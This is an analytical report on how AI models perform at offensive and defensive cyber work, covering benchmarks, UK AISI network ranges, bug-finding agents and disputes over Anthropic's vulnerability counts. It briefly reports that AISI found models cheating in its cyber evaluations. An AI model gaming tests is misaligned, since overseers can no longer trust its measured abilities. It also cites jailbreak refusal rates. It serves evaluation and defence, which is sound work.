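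In June, Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter for Lawfare, concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the argument over Mythos was beside the point. He agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that governments and companies could no longer keep powerful offensive AI in safe hands. His conclusion goes too far, because each new closed model gives defenders another few months, which is enough for a browser maker to find and fix hundreds of flaws and send the patches to most of its users. Who gets access first matters less for power companies and others that can't replace their old equipment in that time.

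## Benchmarks, competitions and simulated attacks

People arguing over access assume that each new model is much better at security work than the last. Developers and outside testers check this with puzzles, collections of known flaws and simulated networks. Very few of these tests set attackers against defenders.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the contestant retrieves a hidden answer, or flag, that a computer can check, so testers can easily run many attempts. The contestant also knows that a solution exists, which someone attacking real software rarely knows.

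OpenAI's scores, which rose from 27% to 76% in 2025, depend on how many tries a model gets. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually runs each challenge 16 times and reports the chance of at least one success in 12 tries. By that measure, a model that solved each challenge one time in ten would score about 72%.

Anthropic tested Claude on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions, leaving out three that were hard to set up. With ten attempts at each puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% in autumn 2025, compared with 35.9% for a Claude model from February 2025. In one puzzle, the model had to pick malicious software out of recorded network traffic and decrypt it. Claude took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need at least an hour. Anthropic's 76.5% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's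 76%, because the two companies used different puzzles and allowed different numbers of tries.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By April 2026, Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on Cybench that a better model could not have scored meaningfully higher.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models have since exceeded AISI's trend.

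### How the budget changes the score

CyberGym is closer to real security work. It contains 1,507 flaws that maintainers have already fixed in open-source programs. For each flaw, the model reads a description and must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws when Anthropic capped spending at $2 per flaw, and 66.7% when it had 30 tries at each, which cost about $45 per flaw. For 100 flaws, the 30-try method would raise the total cost from at most $200 to about $4,500 and reproduce about 38 more flaws, at about $113 for each additional one.

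Repetition also has limits. A third of the flaws resisted all 30 tries, whereas almost none would have if every try on every flaw had a 28.9% chance of success. Some flaws are therefore easy for the model and others are beyond it. An attacker who can choose among many targets can skip the hard ones, but a maintainer who wants a safe program cannot, because a later model may succeed where this one failed. However, maintainers can also afford $45, and they have to search only their own code.

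Extra tries made an even larger difference when the model looked for unreported flaws. Sonnet 4.5 found them in 5% of projects with one try and in over 33% with 30 tries. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A low score from a test with few tries or little computing power is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to release, since a determined attacker can use more of both than the tester did.

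CyberGym is also nearly saturated now. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and noted that the best models can crash at least 95% of the programs if they may use any flaw, not only the intended one.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Turning a crash into a usable attack takes much more work. Anthropic tested whether its models could do that work using flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 further attempts. Mozilla had fixed all of the flaws in the next version of Firefox.

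The result shows a very large difference between two models attacking the same weakened target. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a Firefox user's computer in 181 ways. The target lacked the browser defenses meant to contain an intruder who gets this far, and the 181 figure counts successful attempts, several of which may use the same flaw.

Carlini and colleagues described another internal test, of models' ability to both find and exploit vulnerabilities. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale that ends with full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 260 crashes on the two lowest steps, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 never gained full control.

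By spring 2026 the older public tests were too easy to measure this change, and researchers produced harder ones. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and a program checks which of 16 abilities the model gains. The last of these is the ability to run any code. One of V8's main protective barriers stays on during the test.

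ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions, is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. The model has two hours for each flaw, with security protections switched off. Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures simulated theft from smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues reported the results for all three.

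| Test | What the score counts | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws | Working exploits against the engine alone | 181 | 2 for Opus 4.6 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws that let the model run any code | 21 of 41 | None for any other model in the standard setup |
| ExploitGym | Exploits that use the intended flaw | 157 of 898 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Simulated money taken, from 12 recent cases | $35 million | About $20 million for the next model |

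All the models tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but they differed in what they could do next. The ExploitGym score understates Mythos Preview's success rate, because the benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow this kind of attack. At the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the flaws that do. It also captured 69 more flags by other routes, such as an easier flaw in the same program. The main score excludes these because it is meant to measure one skill, but an attacker could use any route.

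Other unplanned ways of reaching an answer do make a score misleading. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right.

ExploitBench is the least dual-use of these tests. The model receives the patch, so a fix already exists, and an exploit mainly gives defenders a reason to install the fix quickly. An attacker can use the exploit against systems that haven't been patched. A high score supports Microsoft's warning that each patch also discloses a flaw, and it suggests more risk for organizations that patch slowly.

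### Epoch AI's check on the jump

Skeptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and been released without causing a catastrophe. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, combining about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

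Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion over how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and some tests were too nearly saturated to show a difference. The absence of a catastrophe was also weak evidence, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with safeguards.

The review confirmed a large improvement in exploiting flaws but not in finding them, which no unsaturated benchmark measured on its own. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws in their live software, but they had also begun to spend much more on looking for them. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. These abilities save time for people who check reports, and they come partly from the model's skill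 with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

Mythos Preview could do work for which attackers had previously needed an expert. This supports Anthropic's April explanation of the danger better than its March claim that defenders had the advantage.

Epoch AI's index can't show how much defenders gained. Only one of its benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, deals explicitly with defense. In it, a model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules for detecting them, and testers score how well the rules work. If models got much better at detection but no better at attack, the index would hardly move.

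### Finding and patching together

DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge is the main controlled test of defensive work, because the teams' systems had to repair flaws as well as find them. The organizers had planted many of the flaws, so they could count how many of those the systems missed. That isn't possible in an ordinary search of real software, because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

The systems also patched some of the real flaws they found, which makes it less likely that they could handle only artificial ones. The contest supports Google's and Anthropic's claim that AI can help repair flaws as well as find them. It does not show that defenders would get patches to users before attackers exploited the flaws, because no attackers were trying to exploit them.

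Patches are harder to score than crashes. A program can confirm that an old input no longer causes a crash, but a bad patch can pass that check by disabling a needed feature. Anthropic therefore used Sonnet 4.5 to repair flaws from CyberGym and then had Claude compare each patch with the one human maintainers had written. Claude rated 15% of Sonnet 4.5's patches as equivalent.

That figure could be too low, since programmers can often fix a flaw in several correct ways, and a sound patch that differed from the human one would not count. It could also be too high, because Claude graded its own work. Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found the patches functionally identical to the human ones, but they had picked the sample from the highest-scoring patches, so the check is weak evidence about the rest.

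The 15% is not directly comparable with the 66.7% of flaws that the same model could reproduce. Any crash counted as a reproduction, while a patch had to match a particular human solution, and the 66.7% came from 30 tries. The figures therefore don't show that AI was over four times as good at attack as at repair, though Anthropic itself considered patching the harder task. The 15% is best read as an early sign that a general-purpose model could write some good patches before anyone had trained it extensively to do so.

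### The UK's simulated networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test models on whole attacks. A model receives a goal and has to plan its own way there, combine many steps and recover when one fails. AISI can count how many steps the model completes. A range is therefore a better test of an intrusion than a puzzle, which one clever idea may solve.

AISI's staff had planted a route in its earlier ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step attacks and continued improvement on puzzles. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Every other model had failed it. These ranges had no active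 defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Security experts reviewed the design, the network has automated security controls, and no one deliberately built in a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models got through the network in every completed run without human help.

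Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought more time or different instructions might have helped it. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For the first time in its ranges, AISI saw models do original security research, forming and testing their own ideas about the network and building their own tools.

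Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to signs of an intruder.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

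The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. An attacker had less to search but no careless employees to deceive, so these differences could make an attack easier or harder. The models had no internet access, which would normally be a handicap. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But all 12 runs used the same network, and more runs on it would not show how the model would do against a hospital or a bank with different equipment. Because the models had extra access, the test shows that they could move through a hardened network from inside, but is weaker evidence that they could have broken in from the internet.

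The safeguards are a separate obstacle for attackers. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about eight requests. In practice, a refused request may keep failing no matter how often someone repeats it. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk. These safeguards make an attack slower and riskier, but the refusal rate alone doesn't measure by how much.

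A penetration test that costs a few hundred dollars is promising for a company that wants to test its own defenses. The NCSC drew a more urgent conclusion in its response, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Both readings are reasonable, because the attack becomes cheaper for both the network's owner and an intruder. The owner must then pay to repair whatever the test finds, and AISI did not measure that cost.

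### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI uses such tests to decide how strictly to control a model. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

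In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, so it delayed the release. It confirmed the Critical rating at the start of September and gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November.

AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating, particularly the part about carrying out a new attack from a general goal. Evidence from the security firm Irregular is more mixed. The firm's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall gain is large, although the labels may not match what is difficult for a model, since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite",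 which suggests that some real systems were still beyond Astra.

A Critical rating describes what a model could do if misused. It doesn't mean that attackers will win, so OpenAI can consider a Critical model dangerous and still argue that trusted defenders need it.

### Tests with a live defender

Nearly all the scores so far measure the skill of one side, so companies can cite the same kind of result as a promise or a warning. Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5's puzzle scores to urge defenders to adopt AI, while OpenAI used its own models' rising scores to justify both tools for defenders and tighter safeguards. The scores give some support to all of these recommendations, but they can't show which side gains more.

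Including a live defender would let testers examine the intruder's dilemma, the idea that a defender needs to spot only one sign of an attack. They could measure how soon the defender noticed the intruder, what the intruder had taken by then, and whether the defender removed the intruder. They would also need to count false alarms and interruptions to ordinary work, because a defender could stop every attack by cutting every connection, but doing so would also stop a hospital from operating.

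The most useful test would run the same attack with AI on neither side, on one side, and on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 40% of the time when nobody has AI, 90% when only they have it, and 50% when both sides do. The defenders' AI cuts the success rate from 90% to 50%, but attackers are still better off than before AI arrived. A test that compared only the last two cases would make AI appear to favor defenders.

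Public results from tests with a responding defender are scarce. The security company Alias Robotics tested AI attackers against an automated defender that closed network connections and changed security rules during the attack. Its paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup, and that the defender stopped every attack in several military-style networks. This suggests that tests without an active defender overstate what an attacker could do against an alert opponent.

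But Alias Robotics was promoting its own defensive technology. Even with the defender active, attackers in the worst setup succeeded more than half the time. The defender was also software that could act immediately, whereas many organizations have a few tired analysts or nobody at all. For them, Zero Energy's unwatched network may be the more realistic test.

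## Bug-finding agents on real software

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all built bug-finding agents, AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities with little human direction and may propose patches. Each company presents the flaws its agent finds as a gain for defenders. Searches of real software have an advantage over benchmarks built from old flaws, because a model can't have memorized a zero-day from its training data. But the companies publish very different amounts about cost, false alarms and human help, so their counts of flaws found are hard to compare.

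### How an agent searches a program

Carlini and colleagues described Anthropic's fairly simple setup for Mythos Preview. Staff put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The search then had five steps.

1. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5.
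2. Separate copies of the model each take a different file, starting with the highest ranks, so that they don't all report the same bug. Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about a possible mistake, such as a length that the program never checks.
3. The agent runs the program to test the hypothesis, and revises it or drops it if nothing goes wrong.
4. If the program misuses memory, an automatic checker stops it and records the error. The agent then writes a report with instructions for reproducing the problem.
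5. Another copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting". This removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

People do little during the search, but they choose the target, build the setup and check the results. Anthropic sends the reports it considers most serious to outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw before anyone tells the maintainer.

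At the review stage of Microsoft's system, one group of agents proposes flaws and another, which may run on a different company's model, tries to refute them. Two different models are less likely to share a blind spot than two copies of the same one. But every filter also discards some real flaws. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that, of 52 benchmark flaws the system missed, the reviewing agents had wrongly rejected 10. The system failed to produce an input that proved the flaw in another 34 cases, and it failed to spot the flaw at all in only eight.

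### Why memory errors are easier to confirm

A program that reserves memory for 100 characters and then writes 101 has made a memory error, whatever the program is for. A tool called a sanitizer can detect this automatically because it tracks which memory the program may use. Carlini and colleagues wrote that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

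Not every real bug is a vulnerability. Mozilla counted only 22 of the Firefox bugs as vulnerabilities. Some crashes do no harm, and others need an input that an attacker can't supply. The crash check shows whether an error occurred, but people still have to decide how much it matters.

Logic errors are much harder to confirm because they break only the rules of a particular program. Suppose a hospital's records system lets a billing clerk open psychiatric notes. The system runs normally and triggers no sanitizer errors. Whether the clerk's access is a flaw depends on the hospital's rules, which may not be in the code. An agent has to infer what the programmer intended, and it can get this wrong.

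Carlini and colleagues said Mythos Preview was good at making this inference and had found several ways to log in to web applications without a password. They also acknowledged that they could validate reports of memory errors almost perfectly, but not reports of flaws like these. Agents now report many flaws that cause no crash. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, described a search of 25 projects that found protections that had silently stopped working. A very low false-alarm rate for memory errors therefore may not hold for an agent's other findings.

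### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have reported

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built the agent Big Sleep. By November 2024 it had found its first flaw in real software, in the widely used open-source database engine SQLite. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) wrote that only attackers had known of another SQLite flaw, that they were about to use it, and that Google had "cut it off beforehand". He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

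If the account is right, this is an unusually clear gain for defenders, because the fix closed a secret flaw that attackers already knew about. But Google refused to share details of how it foiled the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Abdullahi (2025) also reported in *Google’s Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit* that Google's threat analysts had seen signs of the coming attack before Big Sleep found the flaw. The analysts may have told the agent roughly where to look, which would have made the search much easier. The case is evidence for combining human intelligence work with AI, but it doesn't show how often an agent would find such a flaw alone. Walker gave no total number of flaws found, cost or false-alarm rate, though Google lists the flaws it has disclosed on a public tracker.

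OpenAI introduced its agent Aardvark in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. The agent reads a whole project and writes a threat model (a description of what the software should protect and where an attacker could reach it). It then checks each commit (a recorded change to the code), tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and attaches a proposed patch for a person to review. OpenAI said in *Introducing Aardvark* that the agent had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. OpenAI also said that it had found flaws in open-source software, ten of which had received identifiers in CVE, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities.

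In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Codex Security now in research preview* that the agent had scanned over 1.2 million commits in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Critical findings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of commits, which OpenAI took as a sign that the agent wasn't overwhelming reviewers with noise. A low alert rate means less to read, but it doesn't show that the alerts were right, since an agent that flagged 792 commits at random would have the same rate. OpenAI also said that false positives had fallen by more than half but didn't give the starting rate, so the drop could have been from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%.

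OpenAI's more recent figures are better evidence because they include the judgment of outsiders. In a project called Patch the Planet, experts from the security firm Trail of Bits check what the models find and test the patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 open-source projects, 1,885 issues and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers had accepted. A maintainer who accepts a patch has agreed that the code needed changing, but not every accepted patch fixes a serious vulnerability. OpenAI has not published what any of these searches cost.

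In May 2026, Microsoft announced a bug-finding system, code-named MDASH, that runs more than 100 specialized agents on several companies' models. Several of its developers came from the team that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and authentication, four of them critical. One flaw involved six source files, and the best evidence for it was that code elsewhere performed the same operation correctly. A later round found ten more flaws in Windows components.

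To measure what MDASH misses, Microsoft also ran it on a small private program with 21 planted flaws, which the company uses to interview security researchers. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. The program could not have been in any model's training data, so the result is good evidence that MDASH can find flaws of that type, but it comes from one run on one small program.

Microsoft then ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It found 27 of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed in the first component over five years, and all seven in the second. These results are weaker evidence because Microsoft had designed the agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, which may have included some of the same flaws, and had written a special tool for proving flaws in the first component. Microsoft warned that the figures don't predict how many future flaws the system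 will find, and it gave no cost for any of this work.

### What a search costs

Anthropic has published more about cost than the other three companies. Its OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers network connections. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A search of the video program FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

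The full $20,000 is a better estimate of the cost of finding the OpenBSD flaw than $50, but the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost about $500 in computing. The $20,000 excludes wages for the people who prepared the search and checked the results. If a specialist who costs $150 an hour spends four hours on each report, checking a flaw costs $600, more than finding it. As models get cheaper, human checking will make up a growing share of the total cost.

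A maintainer who wants a safe program has to pay for all thousand runs and check every report, while an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw. Attackers also don't need to write careful reports or work out which of 40 flaws is the most urgent. But many of the findings would be useless to them. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that someone could trigger from another machine, but the kernel's layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them remotely.

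### From 23,019 candidates to nearly 3,900 serious flaws

By May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

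Anthropic then projected that the scans had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. It multiplied all 6,202 reports by 62.4%, which gives about 3,870. People had confirmed 1,094 of these. The other 2,780 or so are an estimate for the 4,450 reports that nobody had checked yet.

The estimate assumes that the unchecked reports are as reliable as the checked ones. With a sample of 1,752, chance would shift the total by only a hundred or so. The way Anthropic chose the sample matters much more, because its policy was to send the most severe bugs for checking first, and the remaining reports may be less reliable. If those reports proved serious at half the rate, the total would be about 2,500. The projection also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, some of which may be more severe than rated.

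By April, experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In the May sample, only 69% of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical kept a high or critical rating. The early success rate did not hold as the sample grew, and the May projection also extrapolates from a sample's success rate.

Later figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard of its open-source findings (Anthropic, 2026). The November column in the table covers all severity levels and all Claude models, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from May.

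| Stage | May 2026, rated high or critical | November 2, 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Judged high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | No total given |

The November rate of 94.2% covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had checked. It also counts a flaw as real if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer will probably never fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it. The 37,966 candidates are therefore leads, and nobody knows how many are vulnerabilities.

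Some of the leads are also duplicates. Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report, and by November it had marked over 1,600 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates, which it defines as findings that match another of its own findings. The raw counts were therefore too high. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but under Anthropic's definition they don't show how often outsiders find the same flaws.

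Maintainers have had a worse experience than one would expect from the 94.2% figure. Of the 5,087 reports they had received by November, 3,225 came straight from Anthropic without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November, he and his colleagues had dealt with 25 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to figures from Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and from VulnCheck. In May, the curl team had spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed Mythos finds and were left with one minor flaw.

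Curl is only one project, and people have searched it very thoroughly, so its results are probably worse than average. But broader evidence suggests that the model overrates its finds. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own software, but they also know better than an outsider which parts an attacker can reach.

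### The dispute over Anthropic's claims

Bruce Schneier has been one of the best-known critics of how Anthropic presented these results. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (April 2026), he accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help. But he called the launch "very much a PR play" and noted that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper, public models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he wrote that the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true". He also found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

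A reader replied to the April post that, as they understood it, Aisle had told the small models exactly where to look, and that the same models often reported flaws in code that had already been fixed. This would matter a lot in practice. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), ten of which contain a flaw. A model that recognizes all ten but also raises a false alarm on a tenth of the others will produce 1,009 reports, 999 of them wrong. An automatic crash check could remove most of the false alarms about memory errors, though it would take extra computing. It would not help with logic errors, so a model that is better at telling flawed code from sound code is more useful there.

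Other evidence partly supports Schneier. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) reported in February that the company's staff had found over 500 flaws in open-source software with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. Microsoft also used generally available models to get its first MDASH benchmark results, and argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. But better models do help, even inside a good system. When Microsoft later gave newer models the 52 flaws that MDASH had missed, they solved 19 to 23 of them.

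Schneier's flat denial goes further than this evidence supports, especially since he also complained that Anthropic had not released the data needed to judge. Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview suggest a real improvement over Opus 4.6, but they don't isolate the effect of the model. No company has published a fair test, which would give several models the same unfamiliar code, the same budget and the same reviewers, without telling the reviewers which model wrote each report.

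Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since in April maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Its policy is to publish within 90 days of reporting a flaw, plus up to 45 more. In the meantime it publishes a hash of each report, a short code computed from the full text. Nobody can recover the report from the hash, but changing a single letter of the report would produce a different hash. When Anthropic releases the report, anyone can therefore check that the text, including the severity ratings, hasn't changed since the hash was published.

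The hashes address the suspicion that Anthropic might invent or improve its findings afterwards. They can't show how Mythos compares with other models, or that a flaw is real or serious before its report is published. In June, VulnCheck found it odd that Anthropic's announcement had named only one flaw and that this flaw was missing from the ledger. The flaw is now on the dashboard, along with dozens of others in well-known programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. By November, maintainers and others had issued 733 identifiers and advisories for the findings, although one flaw can have two. These records show that Claude has found many real vulnerabilities in important software.

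Anthropic also cited its partners, who it said had found over ten thousand high or critical flaws in their own software in the first month or so. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model's false alarm rate was better than human testers'. These partners know their own software and have little reason to waste time on imaginary flaws, so their accounts are good evidence that the model is useful. They are weaker evidence for the exact numbers, because Anthropic chose which reports to quote, the partners received free use of the model, and few of them published their data.

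### When a found flaw helps defenders

All four companies count a discovered flaw as a gain for defenders, for somewhat different reasons. Google gave the example of finding a flaw that attackers had kept secret. OpenAI calls its agent "defender-first" because it checks new code as programmers write it. Anthropic argued that attackers will use AI to find weaknesses faster, but that defenders who move quickly can find and patch the same ones. Microsoft wrote that AI had reversed the positions of defenders and attackers and put defenders ahead, but it had timed only its own search for flaws, so it had no evidence about which side was faster.

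A discovery helps defenders only if they act on it. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 reports of these confirmed findings had reached maintainers, partly because nobody had time to send more. Anthropic had also reported some flaws without outside confirmation, and maintainers had patched 629 of all the flaws it had reported by then.

The value of a fix also depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. If Google's account is accurate, an attacker probably would have used the SQLite flaw. The benefit is less certain for a 27-year-old flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. It might have stayed hidden for another 27 years, in which case the patch mainly revealed it. But old flaws are less likely to stay hidden as attackers get better models, since a flaw that one model can find for $20,000 is one that another could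 find too. There is therefore more reason to search old code now than when only people could do it.

VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, which is some evidence that attackers haven't wanted these flaws. VulnCheck took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that most attackers had not yet used models this capable. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often attackers independently find the same flaws, which attackers don't disclose.

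The number of flaws left in a program matters more than the number that defenders have removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 200 flaws equally useful to an attacker, whose search has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the maker fixes 100 of the flaws, the attacker still has a 99% chance of finding one. If the maker fixes 190, the chance falls to 40%. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few flaws, so a large number of discovered flaws can be good or bad news, depending on how many remain.

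There are signs that many flaws remain in some programs. MDASH's first published findings included a flaw in the part of Windows that handles web requests that could let an attacker crash a server. In a later round, it found a much worse flaw in the same component that could let an attacker run code. The second finding shows that one pass by a good agent had not made the component safe. It doesn't show that the flaws will never run out, because Microsoft had improved the system between rounds and may have searched more widely.

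The companies' inference is soundest when developers scan their own code and fix it before release, which Anthropic hopes will become normal. Codex Security can work this way because it checks each new commit. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. But Codex Security also searches a project's history when someone first connects it, and OpenAI's totals don't separate new mistakes from flaws already in users' code. A count of the serious flaws caught before release, and of those later models found in the same software, would be much better evidence of a lasting advantage for defenders than any total published so far.

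## Whether defenders fix flaws before attackers use them

Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. Google expects AI to eliminate the secret flaws that attackers exploit, Anthropic expects repairs to catch up with discoveries, and OpenAI wants defenders to use a lead that may last only months. All three hopes depend on developers releasing patches before attacks begin and on users installing them. Developers can avoid this problem only by catching flaws before they release the program.

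In April 2026, Google executive deSouza warned in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that the transition to safer code "creates a critical window of risk". Three months later, deSouza claimed a decisive advantage for defenders.

### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from when an attacker has a working exploit until users install the patch. It opens early if attackers find the flaw before the software's maker does. Otherwise it usually opens after the maker releases the patch, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw the patch fixes.

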